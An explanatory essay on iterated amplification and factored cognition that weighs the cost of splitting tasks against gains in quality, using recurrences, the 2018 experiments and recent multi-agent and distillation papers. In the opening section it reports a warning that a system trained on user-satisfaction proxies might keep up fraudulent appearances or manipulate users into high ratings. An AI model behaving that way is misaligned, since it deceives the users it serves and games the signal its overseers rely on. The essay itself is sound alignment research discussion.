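# Whether the cost of splitting a task can cancel the gains from amplification

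## Amplification and the work of splitting a task

Amplification is a way of making a weak problem-solver stronger by letting it call on copies of itself or on trained AI assistants. The solver splits a question into parts, gives each part to a copy or assistant, and combines the results into an answer. AI safety researcher Paul Christiano developed the idea from 2016 onwards as a way to supervise AI systems on tasks that no person can check. But splitting a question also takes work, and a poor split can leave parts as hard as the original. It is an open question how often this work cancels the gains from amplification.

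Amplification is needed because machine learning systems require a training signal, and some tasks don't readily provide one. A training signal is a measure of how well the system is doing, such as the label on a picture or the score in a game. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) sorted tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label an image or judge whether a car is driving well. But no single person can perform, or even judge, tasks such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, which they call "beyond human scale". Waiting to see how the economy does would eventually give a signal, but a system learns very slowly from feedback that takes years. Developers often fall back on a proxy that they can measure now. Christiano and colleagues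 warn that a system trained hard on one such proxy, user-reported satisfaction, might learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

### One round, on a transit system

Iterated amplification requires less of the person. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language account of the same work, assumes that a person can identify clear smaller components of a piece of the task and can do very small instances of the task directly, even if they can't do the whole task.

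Suppose a city must choose between two designs for a public transit system. An AI could learn to imitate human verdicts, but those may be far from the best ones. It could instead learn to predict how transit systems fare in the long run, but each new data point takes ten years to arrive. Christiano and colleagues have a human, H, work with several copies of the current AI, X. H asks the copies to compare the designs' usefulness and total cost, and to search for risks in each. H then weighs the replies to reach a verdict, which requires value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable, as well as facts. The whole team of human and copies is written Amplify^H(X). The choice of subquestions and the way to combine their answers are together called a *decomposition*, or split.

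H could split usefulness further into which groups of riders each design serves badly, how many people will use it, and how long they will wait. H could split cost into construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to trade money now against money later, which leads to interest rates. A subquestion that someone answers without splitting it further is a *leaf*.

Training never runs this whole tree. In each round, H splits the question one level down, and X answers the subquestions directly. X then trains on the questions and the team's answers until it can give directly roughly the same answers that the team reached slowly. This second step is called *distillation*. The improved X assists H in the next round, and repeating the two steps is called *iterated amplification*. At the start X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone. X first learns to answer the simplest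 questions, then questions that one split reduces to those, and so on. The finished model does not contain the tree, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it will generally reach its answers in some other way. They tried the procedure only on five toy algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human.

In the LessWrong post *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), Christiano also described an idealised version of the whole tree. He imagined a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers questions exactly as Hugh would if Hugh had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a further copy, without end. This is *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build it, but it is a target that real training might approximate.

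The comments under that post touch on the work of splitting a task. A commenter called Vaniver noted that if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the tree goes on forever without doing any work. It finishes only if each Hugh answers what he can and otherwise hands down smaller questions. Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked what this gains, since Hugh would seem to get the answer he would have reached unaided, only faster. That may be right if Hugh has unlimited time and patience. The interesting case is one in which each Hugh has, say, an hour, and the tree has to do something Hugh couldn't do alone in that time.

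*Factored cognition* is the study of whether thinking can be divided in this way. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit Ought, describes the idea as breaking reasoning into "many small and mostly independent tasks". Ought also ran experiments on it with human participants. Tasks that are only mostly independent pose a difficulty, because the parts that depend on one another have to exchange information. There is still little evidence on how well this works. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) lists iterated amplification among the proposals that nobody had yet evaluated on realistic tasks, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still treats it as an open question which tasks can be usefully split.

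### The jobs in a split task

To get from the transit question to a verdict by splitting, the team has to do five jobs:

- Choose the parts. H has to see that usefulness, cost and risk between them cover the question. The work of finding a split, apart from the work of answering the parts, is the *decomposition cost*.
- Pass on what each part needs. The copy that estimates maintenance costs needs the design documents. It probably also needs a forecast of ridership, which a different copy is working on.
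- Answer the parts.
- Combine the answers. A cheap design that serves few people has to end up above or below a dear one that serves many.
- Check. A wrong ridership forecast would spoil the estimate of usefulness and the estimate of maintenance at once.

*Overhead* means all the work that exists only because someone split the task: finding the split, passing context, combining and checking. A solver who works alone also checks things, so only the extra checking counts. One of the parts can itself be overhead. In OpenAI's example, a person might divide the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those two kinds of attack might interact. Someone who studied the whole network might come across the interactions along the way, but separating the servers from the routers means having to ask about the interactions separately.

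At the start of training, H chooses every subquestion and combines every answer. Christiano and colleagues then train a second model to imitate those decisions, so H makes fewer of them. They suggest that a very capable X could one day find the subquestions itself. The work would still have to be done, but it would use computation instead of human hours.

Overhead is difficult to measure separately, since a team may fail because the task is hard or because its members coordinate badly. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) pairs language models on tasks that each can solve alone, so that a shortfall reflects coordination. The paper concludes that no single number describes the overhead.

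### What counts as a gain

People who say that splitting works, and people who say that it does not, are often talking about different gains.

One is a *gain in quality*, meaning that the team gives a better answer than one copy does. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which several Claude models research a topic together. In passages quoted on software developer Simon Willison's weblog, a lead model with subordinate models outperformed the lead model alone by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. When asked to identify the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the search and found the answer, while the single model searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

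A *gain in efficiency* is harder to get. It means a better answer for the same total work, or an equally good answer for less. According to the same passages, a multi-model run uses about 15 times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model reads and writes) as an ordinary chat, while a single model working as an agent uses about 4 times as many. The Decoder adds that in Anthropic's tests the number of tokens used explained about 80 percent of the differences in performance. The team did better on the company's own test, but much of the improvement may have come from doing more work, and splitting the task may have been a convenient way to do it.

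Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, tried to remove that confusion. They gave a single model and several kinds of team the same budget of thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers, and asked questions that required several linked facts. The most direct comparison was with a team in which a planner split the question into ordered steps, workers shared the budget and passed messages forward, and a last component wrote the answer. Across four models and two sets of questions, a model working alone with 500 thinking tokens averaged 39.0% accuracy, compared with 37.6% for the step-by-step team and 34.2% for a team that worked on separate subtasks in parallel.

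Those margins are small and do not always favor the single model. The step-by-step team did better with 100 tokens, though Tran and Kiela discount this result because no system reasons usefully with so few. Gemini 2.5 Pro also did better as a team on one set of questions at 500 tokens, but they warn that the budget setting does not reliably control the model's thinking. Overall, the study gives fair evidence that the gains from splitting a task do not make up for the overhead when the questions fit comfortably in one model's context.

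Splitting can help with longer tasks, because a model tends to become less reliable as its context, the text it has to take into account, fills up. A fresh copy avoids that problem, but some information is lost in the handover. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured both effects for one model on one task, reconciling a ledger, and calculated that splitting should begin to help at about ten steps. In their runs of 20, 50 and 100 steps, the split version did better each time. They tested nothing shorter, so the ten-step threshold remains a prediction. Still, a gain in efficiency is possible for some tasks, despite the overhead.

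Christiano and colleagues mainly wanted a usable training signal where none existed. For this, the collaboration has to improve the quality of answers, but it doesn't have to be more efficient. It "just needs to help *at all*", they write. If ten agents together do 10% better than one, X still has something better than itself to learn from. Using ten agents for that improvement would be very inefficient for answering a single question, but it can be worthwhile in training, because distillation teaches X to give the improved answer without the other nine, and the next round starts from there. They acknowledge that dividing an interesting problem into independent pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole.

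Overhead can therefore cancel the gain in efficiency without affecting the better answer or the training signal, as long as someone is willing to provide a large enough budget. If planning and messages use up the budget before the team reaches the smallest subtasks, the team's answer is no better and X learns nothing from it.

### Why the cost still matters

A developer who finds amplification expensive can instead train a system on an easily measured proxy, with less supervision of how it reaches its results. An alignment tax is the extra burden of making an AI system behave as intended, and *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates three kinds: worse performance, more effort and expense in development, and a later release. Amplification could incur any of them. The post argues that such taxes discourage adoption and that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear large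 ones. AI Impacts' *Three kinds of competitiveness* rates iterated amplification as decently "date-competitive", meaning that it could be ready about as early as its rivals, but as less competitive on cost. This rating is one writer's impression, not a measurement. The worry behind it is still reasonable, because a method that produces a good training signal protects nobody if developers choose a cheaper method instead.

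A little bookkeeping helps to locate the trouble. Let *D* be the work that one solver needs to answer a question directly at a given quality. Let *F* be the work of finding a split, *c*₁ to *c*ₙ the work of answering the *n* parts, and *R* the remaining overhead of passing context, combining and checking. Splitting reaches its *break-even point* when

*F* + (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) + *R* = *D*.

Below *D*, splitting saves work. For a task that one solver cannot do at all there is no *D* to compare with, and then the question is only whether the left-hand side is affordable. The cost of splitting can cancel the gain from amplification in three ways:

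- The split is too hard to find. *F* grows until it rivals *D*, because H must understand the transit question almost well enough to answer it before H can see which parts matter. If nobody can find a useful split, there is no better answer and no training signal either.
- The parts are no easier. One or more of the *c*'s stays close to *D*, and a copy of X that could not answer the whole question cannot answer that part. More copies do not help, since each of them is stuck in the same place.
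- The overhead outweighs the saving. The parts really are easier, and together they take less work than *D*, but *F* and *R* add back more than the split saved. The team can still answer well and still train X, at a price that a rival method may not have to pay.

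## How the cost is counted, before and after distillation

The break-even condition *F* + (*c*₁ + … + *c*ₙ) + *R* = *D* compares two ways of getting one answer, and the comparison is fair only if both answers are equally good. Suppose one solver needs *n*² steps to do a task of size *n* directly (from here on, *n* is the size, not the number of parts). A task of size 1,024 then takes 1,048,576 steps, while two tasks of size 512 take 262,144 steps each, or 524,288 together. Cutting the task in half therefore saves 524,288 steps before overhead, and the split reduces the total work if finding the halves, passing on context, combining and checking take fewer steps than that altogether.

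Splitting saves time only because the time needed to do a task directly grows faster than the task's size. If a task twice as large took twice as long, the two halves would together take as long as the whole, and any overhead would make splitting slower.

*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) points out that a language model working through a long task step by step has to process its whole history again at each step, so its token use rises roughly with the square of the number of steps. Handing parts of the task to fresh agents keeps each history short. The advantage is smaller than the square suggests, because caching already processed text avoids much of the reprocessing without any split. On two sets of tasks in the same paper, recursive agents used far more tokens than single agents, because they had learned more laborious strategies that also work on harder problems, while the single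 agents had learned only short, simple ones.

### Splitting all the way down

H can split the halves too, and then the quarters. Let *T*(*n*) be the total work for a task of size *n*, *a* the number of parts at each split, *n*/*b* the size of each part, and *f*(*n*) the overhead of that one split, which takes in both *F* and *R*. Then

*T*(*n*) = *aT*(*n*/*b*) + *f*(*n*).

Computer scientists call such an equation a recurrence. Each level down multiplies the number of questions by *a* but makes every question smaller, and the total depends on which effect is stronger. If the splitting continues down to parts of size 1, the tree has about *n*ᵖ leaves, where *p* = log *a* / log *b*. A standard result, the master theorem, compares the overhead with that number:

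- If *f*(*n*) grows clearly more slowly than *n*ᵖ, most of the work lies in answering the leaves, and the total grows as *n*ᵖ.
- If *f*(*n*) grows at the same rate as *n*ᵖ, every level costs about the same, and the total grows as *n*ᵖ log *n*.
- If *f*(*n*) grows clearly faster than *n*ᵖ (and shrinks steadily from one level to the next), the splits near the top make up most of the work, and the total grows as *f*(*n*).

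The earlier task of size 1,024, cut in two at every level, has ten levels of splits. Each leaf counts as one step. If the overhead of a split equals the size of the question, each level takes 1,024 steps, and the total with the leaves is 11,264. The direct solution takes 93 times as many. If the overhead is the square of the size, the top split alone takes 1,048,576 steps, as many as the direct solution. Each level below takes half as many steps as the one above it, and the total comes to about 2.1 million. When finding where to cut takes as much work as solving the task, splitting only adds work, because the solver still has to solve the parts.

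| Parts at each split | Overhead of a split | Total steps at size 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | None | 1,048,576 |
| Two halves | 1 | 2,047 |
| Two halves | *n* | 11,264 |
| Three of half the size | *n* | 175,099 |
| Four of half the size | *n* | 2,096,128 |
| Two halves | *n*² | 2,096,128 |

The number of parts matters as much as the overhead. In the computer network example, working out how the attacks interact is a third part. If it is as large as the other two, and every level has a third part like this, the total rises from about 11,000 steps to about 175,000. That is still a sixth of the steps needed to do the task directly. With a fourth part of the same size, splitting no longer saves any steps, even though the overhead of each split is as low as before.

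These totals also assume that the parts shrink in proportion to the whole. Suppose that each split leaves two parts that are only one unit smaller than the question. Then

*T*(*n*) = 2*T*(*n* − 1) + 1,

and if a task of size 1 takes one step, the totals for the next sizes are 3, 7 and 15, or 2ⁿ − 1 in general. A task of size 20 already takes 1,048,575 steps. A task of size 64 takes about 18 billion billion.

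Christiano and colleagues used a split of this kind in one of their 2018 experiments. The solver must add up a function's values over all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where each star can be 0 or 1. The split fills the first star with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results. Each additional star doubles the number of questions, so a pattern with six stars takes 64 lookups and 63 additions. Christiano and colleagues state that none of their five splits would make an efficient program if simply run recursively. OpenAI's account of the work refers to "exponentially much effort".

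Running time grows in the same way with current language models. In a *recursive language model*, the prompt sits in a programming environment where the model can inspect it with code and call a model again on pieces of it. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, tested two open models with no recursion, one level and two levels. One level improved accuracy on complex reasoning tasks, but a second level lowered it. On simple retrieval tasks, any recursion lowered accuracy. In one case, the running time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds. Wang calls the growth exponential, though three settings are too few to establish the shape of the curve. Even so, a 96-fold increase would cancel the savings from most splits.

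### What a trained assistant changes

Distillation avoids the full tree by building only one level at a time. Ought calculates that *n* rounds of amplification produce a tree of about 2ⁿ agents if each round adds a level of helpers. If a model instead learns to imitate the team after each round, the next team needs only about three agents, a coordinator and a couple of copies of that model, however many rounds came before.

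Distillation replaces *T*(*n*/*b*) in the recurrence with *C*, the cost of one call to the trained model. The team's work falls from *aT*(*n*/*b*) + *f*(*n*) to *aC* + *f*(*n*). Once the model has also learned to answer the larger question, the cost of an answer is just *C*.

The clearest example among the 2018 tasks is *permutation powering*. Imagine 64 numbered seats, with a card under each that names the seat to move to next, and no two cards naming the same seat. Write σ(*x*) for the seat that someone reaches from seat *x* in one move, and σᵏ(*x*) for the seat after *k* moves. The question is where a person who starts at *x* sits after up to 63 moves, and the only thing that the solver can look up is a single card. The split halves the number of moves:

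- σ²ᵏ(*x*) = σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*))
- σ²ᵏ⁺¹(*x*) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(*x*)))

For 63 moves, the solver finds the seat after 31 moves, then the seat 31 moves on from there, and looks up one more card. Each run of 31 moves is then split into two runs of 15 and a single move, and so on down to single moves. Carried out in full, this takes 63 lookups, the same number as following the cards one by one. Splitting therefore saves no lookups, and someone also has to manage 31 separate questions.

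Now suppose that X has already learned to answer questions about up to 31 moves. H asks X for the seat after 31 moves, asks X again starting from that seat, and looks up one card. That makes two calls and one lookup. X is a neural network of fixed size, so answering a question about 31 moves takes roughly as much computation as answering one about three.

X has to learn this ability in five stages. It first learns runs of two or three moves, which H can work out without help, then runs of four to seven, and so on up to runs of 32 to 63. Christiano and colleagues drew training questions from all five ranges with equal probability. In the full tree for 63 moves, 16 of the 31 questions are about runs of just three moves. The solver answers each one from scratch, while X needs only enough practice to learn the pattern.

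One of the other splits cannot run without a trained assistant. To find the first point on the shortest path from *x* to *y*, H asks X that same question. H also gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of *x*, and keeps the better of the two. As a plain recursive program, this would never finish, because answering the question requires asking it again. It works in training because the comparison improves X's current guess a little, even when that guess is poor. This avoids the endless passing on of questions that Vaniver noticed in HCH.

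Distillation has to replace entire branches of the tree, because automating most of the individual steps would not be enough. Ought considers a model that takes over 90% of the actions in an exponentially large tree and concludes that the remainder would still be unmanageable. If the tree doubles at each level, removing 90% of it shrinks it only as much as removing a little over three levels. The model also has to learn to replace branches from an amount of data that does not grow exponentially. If it can, Ought accepts splits that would take an absurd amount of computation to run, such as enumerating every possible outcome to compute a probability, as long as they are correct. But according to the talk, some domains "would almost certainly resist efficient distillation", and those would still require running the whole tree.

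Distillation removes the cost of running the tree again for every new question. In exchange it brings a cost of its own, which the developer pays once. Let *G* be everything spent on training, including the splits that went into it, and let *Q* be the number of questions that the finished model later answers. The cost per question is then *G*/*Q* + *C*, and distillation is cheaper than running the tree when

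*Q* > *G* / (*T*(*n*) − *C*).

If running a tree takes as much work as 1,000 calls to the model, and training takes as much as 10 million, training saves work overall after about 10,000 questions. A product with many users would reach that number quickly, unlike a city with a single question about its transit system. If the tree is too large for anyone to run, this comparison doesn't apply, and training is the only way to get the answer.

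The work of finding splits becomes part of *G*. The developer spreads this work over all later questions, but somebody still has to do it, and a model trained on bad splits learns bad answers. X also learns the team's mistakes and adds some of its own.

*AgentArk* (2026) illustrates the same exchange by distilling debates among several models into one model, which then answers in a single pass. Ordinary fine-tuning of a student model with 8 billion parameters on single reasoning traces took about six hours on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. That figure excludes the debates that generated the traces, and a version of the method that also supervises the reasoning steps needs more compute.

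A fast model may also handle unfamiliar questions less well than the slow procedure. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal outcome, in which a model *internalizes* a slow procedure by giving the same output on every input in less time. The procedure may query the original model many times but may not change it, which is also true of a team that consults copies of X. In the experiments, small transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models) tracked the state of a simple machine, such as a counter that returns to zero after reaching its limit. At first the models wrote out every intermediate state. The researchers then gradually removed these written states until the models gave the final state directly.

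The more steps a model absorbed, the worse it did on sequences generated differently from the training sequences. It had tended to learn a shortcut that worked for the usual inputs. The tasks are tiny, and the size of the effect in a large language model could be quite different. But the result is a reason not to assume that *C* is enough to get the same answer the tree would have given. It may be enough for familiar questions, but for unusual ones a developer may have to go back to the slow procedure or accept lower quality, and then the break-even condition no longer makes a fair comparison.

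The same paper also shows that intermediate steps can help with learning. One task is to tell whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions of a string is odd or even. This is computationally hard to learn from inputs and final answers alone. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn it by first writing out the steps and then dropping them one at a time. Intermediate work can therefore be worth the extra computation even when the final answers are readily available.

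### Five tasks and a ready-made splitter

Christiano and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from splits alone, without seeing a correct final answer to any question that needs splitting. For each task, H was a program that could split a question and combine the replies. Table entries, such as a single card in the seating example, count as *primitive questions*, which H can look up and always gets right.

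| Task | Question | Split | Queries to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does *x* end up after *k* moves? | Two runs of half as many moves, plus one move if *k* is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of variable *x*? | Look up the definition of *x*, evaluate the two variables in it, look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum over all matching strings? | Fill the first star with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
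| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains *x*? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from *x* to *y*? | Find the first point on the path and ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

Four processes ran in parallel. In the first, H answered sample questions with help from X, and the system recorded each subquestion and each final answer. In the second, H′ trained on these records to imitate H. In the third, H′ answered a much larger number of questions, also with help from X. In the fourth, X trained on those answers. The difficulty rose in steps, from problems of size 8 to size 64, each time X predicted the answers from the third process with at least 85% accuracy.

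The researchers also trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers, and it needed tens of millions of them. Iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H, and it learned all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown, according to the paper. OpenAI described the goal as matching ordinary supervised learning with less information, and the results show that.

Producing the answers roughly doubled the computation per question. The team called X and H′ between 3 and 10 times to answer a question, then trained X on that answer about 10 times before discarding it, so producing an answer took about as long as learning from it. A parallel worker produced the answers, so training took no longer in wall-clock time. The team also had X process each table of facts once and reuse the result for every question and subquestion about it. This sped up training about tenfold,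 but would be harder to do if each subquestion needed different background material.

A factor of two is small beside the exponentially growing trees described earlier, and it comes from training on one level of splits at a time. But the figures for H understate how much splitting went on. The training runs lasted between 100,000 and 200,000 batches of 50 contexts each, with 64 or 128 questions per context by the end. At 64 questions, 100,000 batches make 320 million training examples, or about 32 million different questions if X sees each of them ten times. The true number is lower because the early problems were smaller, but H′ must still have split questions millions of times, after learning from a few thousand demonstrations by H. How far a model can replace an expert in this way depends on how well it can learn to imitate the splits, and the splits here followed short, exact rules.

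Comparing thousands of queries with millions of labels also leaves out what each one costs. On the reading least favourable to amplification, the direct method needs only 10 million labels and amplification needs 24,000 queries, so amplification is cheaper as long as a query costs less than about 400 times as much as a label. A query easily stays under that limit when the split is a fixed rule. For the transit system, though, a good split might take a planner several days while a label for a small question might take a minute, which would exceed the limit. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more queries, because imitating a human's splits might take a high-quality language model. They still expect splits to be easier to learn than solutions, because they consider splitting "strictly easier" than solving without help, a claim that needs separate examination.

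The experiments cannot tell us the value of *F*, because the researchers wrote the splitters themselves, for problems with known solutions, and nobody had to search for a split. The researchers acknowledge that the results do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn such messy splits. They also made sure that the mix of training questions covered the subquestions. In a real application, someone would have to work out in advance which subquestions will come up, or find a way to collect them during training, which would add to the overhead.

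### Why a split only has to help "at all"

The transit example shows why Christiano and colleagues expect even an inefficient split to help. One copy of X gets only the question, while another also gets answers about ridership, cost and risk. If those answers are at all useful, the second copy will do better, and X can learn from its conclusions.

Christiano and colleagues add two reasons why copies of X should be easier to coordinate than people. The copies can work one after another, as they have to in the seating example, where the second run of moves starts from the seat the first one reached. The copies are also trained only to answer the question in front of them, so nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting incentives. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite such difficulties, which Christiano and colleagues take as support for their assumption.

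In practice, some of the team's advantage over X can be lost in distillation. Suppose that quality is measurable on a scale where improvements multiply, and that the team does 10% better than X in every round. If X learned everything the team knew, its quality would double after a little over seven rounds. If X loses 5% of the team's quality each time it learns, doubling takes about sixteen rounds. If it loses 10%, each round leaves X slightly worse than before. In the 2018 runs, X always trailed the team it was imitating, but by little enough for progress to continue. The requirement that the team do better than X "at all" should therefore read "by more than is lost in training".

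An inefficient split also requires more rounds. With a gain of 1% per round and no losses, doubling takes about seventy rounds, compared with about seven at 10%, and the developer pays for new answers and new training in each. The argument shows that a poor split can still provide a signal, but not that anyone can afford to follow it all the way. The argument also has to hold in every round, and a person who can usefully coordinate weak copies of X may have little to add once X is strong.

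Another option is for several copies of X to each answer the whole question and then vote. This takes less computation than splitting the question, because there is no split to make and there are no parts to combine. But voting is least dependable on the problems from which the model has most to learn. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well voting works for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. It picked out 9,218 problems on which at most six of the model's eight attempts agreed. On 28% of these, no answer appeared in at least half the attempts, and on the others the most common answer was wrong 31% of the time.

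A simple calculation in the paper suggests why results could be better on easier problems. Suppose a problem has *k* steps and the model gets each one right with a probability of at most *q*. If two attempts reach the same final answer only when they agree on every step, they do so with a probability of at most *q*ᵏ. With *q* = 0.9 and 20 steps, that limit is about 12%. On a single step, agreement is common and usually means that the answer is right. Chen and colleagues call this calculation deliberately simplified because it ignores the model's systematic mistakes.

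### Language models that train on easier problems

Several groups have since trained language models on easier problems derived from harder ones. The closest to the 2018 procedure is *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which uses splits only to produce training answers. The starting model solves the parts, a fixed rule combines the results, and the trained model then answers whole problems in one pass. The paper also compares this with splitting each question at the time of use, but its fixed rules do not work for every question. For long additions, the rule cuts the numbers into blocks of 3 to 7 digits, adds each block and joins the results. This fails when a digit carries from one block into the next, and only 23.3% of the test sums had no such carries. A similar rule for finding the longest run of a repeated symbol fails when a run crosses a boundary, and was valid for 66.2% of the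 test strings.

Someone building a training set can choose only sums that split cleanly, which isn't an option when a particular sum needs an answer. The formula for *G* and *Q* does not include this saving. A way of splitting that works on only a quarter of all questions is nearly useless for answering them, but it may be good enough for training if the model can then answer the rest by itself.

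Other systems skip the combining step. They generate easier problems related to the hard one and train the model on them. In Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025), *LADDER*, a model wrote simpler variants of integrals, then simpler variants of those, up to three levels down. It made about 500 variants of each of ten training problems. Training on these variants raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, from 1% to 82% on 100 test problems. When the model trained on only the ten original problems, its accuracy never exceeded 3% and then fell to zero, so the easier problems were necessary.

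About 8% of the variants were effectively unsolvable, and many more were harder than the problems they were supposed to simplify, since changing one coefficient can turn an easy integral into a difficult one. These variants gave the model no reward, but generating and checking answers to them still used computation. The method also depends on a numerical check of whether an integral is right, which is the kind of training signal that amplification is supposed to do without.

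Simonds and Yoshiyama also tried training for one question at a time. For each problem that the trained 7-billion-parameter model still got wrong on the MIT Integration Bee's qualifying exam, they generated about 800 variants, trained for 100 steps, and then restored the old weights. The score rose from 73% to 90%, although they counted a problem as solved if any attempt during those steps was correct. In the formula above, *Q* = 1 here because all the compute for each round of training goes toward a single answer.

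Chen and colleagues use neither labels nor an outside checker. Their method, STONE, has the model write three easier problems for each hard one and try each eight times. It keeps up to two on which the attempts mostly agree. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, is given the hard problem along with worked solutions to the easier ones. The student gets only the hard problem, writes an attempt, and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. After training, the student answers without extra calls.

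The computing time, measured in hours on one H100, varies greatly with how the model prepares the easier problems. In *thinking mode*, the model writes a long private chain of reasoning before each answer.

| Model | Mode | Writing and solving easier problems | Training | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Without thinking | 9.3 | 16.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking | 127.3 | 16.6 | 2.7 |
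| Qwen3-8B | Without thinking | 15.3 | 22.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking | 159.3 | 24.3 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Without thinking | 16.6 | 34.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Thinking | 32.1 | 36.4 | 2.7 |

Identifying the hard problems took another 7 to 13 hours per model, shared between the two modes. For the Qwen models in thinking mode, preparing the easier problems took more than six times as many hours as training on them. Qwen3-4B ended up with suitable easier problems for 7,338 hard ones, but training used only 4,800. The work would have taken about three times as many hours if Chen and colleagues had not first set aside the problems that the model could already answer consistently.

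The gains with and without thinking are not directly comparable. Without thinking, Qwen3-4B rose from 41% to 54%, still far below the 75% it scores in thinking mode with no extra training. The large gains also depend on the model family, as the Gemma rows show. In thinking mode, worked solutions to easier problems helped the student only about as much as a solution to the hard problem itself. Every method's scores come from whichever saved version of the model did best on each test, so they are somewhat inflated.

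One result bears directly on the "at all" argument. Without thinking, the teacher solved 46.1% of a sample of hard problems with no help, 47.0% with the easier problems in view, and 91.0% with a correct solution in view. Yet under the same training recipe, the student gained 13.2 points from the easier problems and only about 4 from the correct solutions. The student's large gain alongside the teacher's tiny one is weaker support for Christiano and colleagues than it looks, because the student was learning from the teacher's comments on the student's attempts, not from the teacher's answers. The safer reading is that the gap between team and single copy, on which their argument rests, is a poor predictor of how much a model will learn.

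Easier problems can also come from the task itself, so nobody has to write them. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), a model learns to add or multiply short numbers from correct examples, answers slightly longer problems, and trains on its own answers before moving on to even longer ones. Nobody splits the problems, so *F* is zero, although the training set grows with every round. The approach needs tasks with an obvious scale of difficulty, such as the number of digits. A transit system has no such scale, so the easier questions have to come from somebody's understanding of the problem.

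Where no fixed rule provides the split, developers have begun to train the splitter, which makes *F* an explicit part of the training cost. *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026) trains one model to propose subproblems for every problem, solve them in order, and then attempt the original. The model also splits new questions when it answers them, so the cost of finding a split recurs with each one. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a separate splitter first, because paying people to write example splits would be too expensive. The splitter is rewarded when its subquestions help another model reach the known correct answer. It then writes subquestions for the whole training set, and the final solver learns with their help.

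*Recursive Language Models* (2025) uses a stronger model to teach a smaller one how to split tasks. The researchers recorded a 480-billion-parameter model working through tasks recursively, filtered out faulty runs, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the rest in 48 H100 hours. The small model became better and faster at working recursively, but it still has to run a tree for each question. This kind of distillation therefore lowers the overhead at every split without changing the recurrence.

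## Finding a good split can be as hard as solving the task

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues called splitting a task "strictly easier than solving the task without the aid of X". That same year, Ought seems to have reached the opposite view about tasks that involve understanding language. It judged that getting the split right is "substantially harder than solving the object-level task", meaning the original question.

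### Two comparisons

Ought's task is to say whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither. A fluent reader sees in a second or two that "Nobody was hurt in the fire" contradicts "Two people went to hospital with burns from the fire". Ought wants a split that doesn't rely on this fluency, because it doesn't help with a language that none of the readers know. The split might work out the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of all pairs of phrases in it. A sentence of 20 words contains 210 unbroken phrases, which form 21,945 pairs, and someone has to find rules that give the right meaning for every pair.

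The two claims are compatible because they compare the splitter with different people. A person who works "without the aid of X", but by the same method, has to find the split, answer the parts and combine the answers. With X's help, H doesn't have to answer the parts, so H does less work as long as the parts take any work. Ought compares the splitter with a fluent reader, who uses a different and much faster method. Suppose finding the split takes 10 hours, answering the parts takes 1,000 hours, and the reader needs two seconds. The splitter then spends about 1% as long as someone who follows the whole method alone, but 18,000 times as long as the reader.

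"Strictly easier" could also mean that having X available never adds work, because H can always ignore X and answer alone. That is true, but it counts answering without a split as a kind of split, and it shows only that H's task is no harder than before.

When no single person can do a task, there is no one fluent at it to compare with. The claim by Christiano and colleagues also doesn't show that anyone can split such a task. Splitting a transit question could be easier than answering it without help and still be too hard for everyone at the planning office.

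Ought's comparison also has a weakness, because it compares the time needed to find a general method with the time needed to produce a single answer. Once found, the rules work for every pair of sentences. If finding them took 10,000 hours and a reader needs ten seconds per pair, the rules would make up for that time after 3.6 million pairs, not counting the time needed to apply them. An automated system could easily process that many.

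Problems far beyond the person in charge are a greater difficulty because they require general methods for learning and for reasoning with new concepts. Ought thinks these methods are harder to get right than its simple examples, such as estimating a quantity from upper and lower bounds. It compares the project to early AI research, which tried to write down the rules of thought and mostly failed. Unlike those early researchers, Ought can use distillation to make an inefficient split practical, but somebody still has to find a split that is correct.

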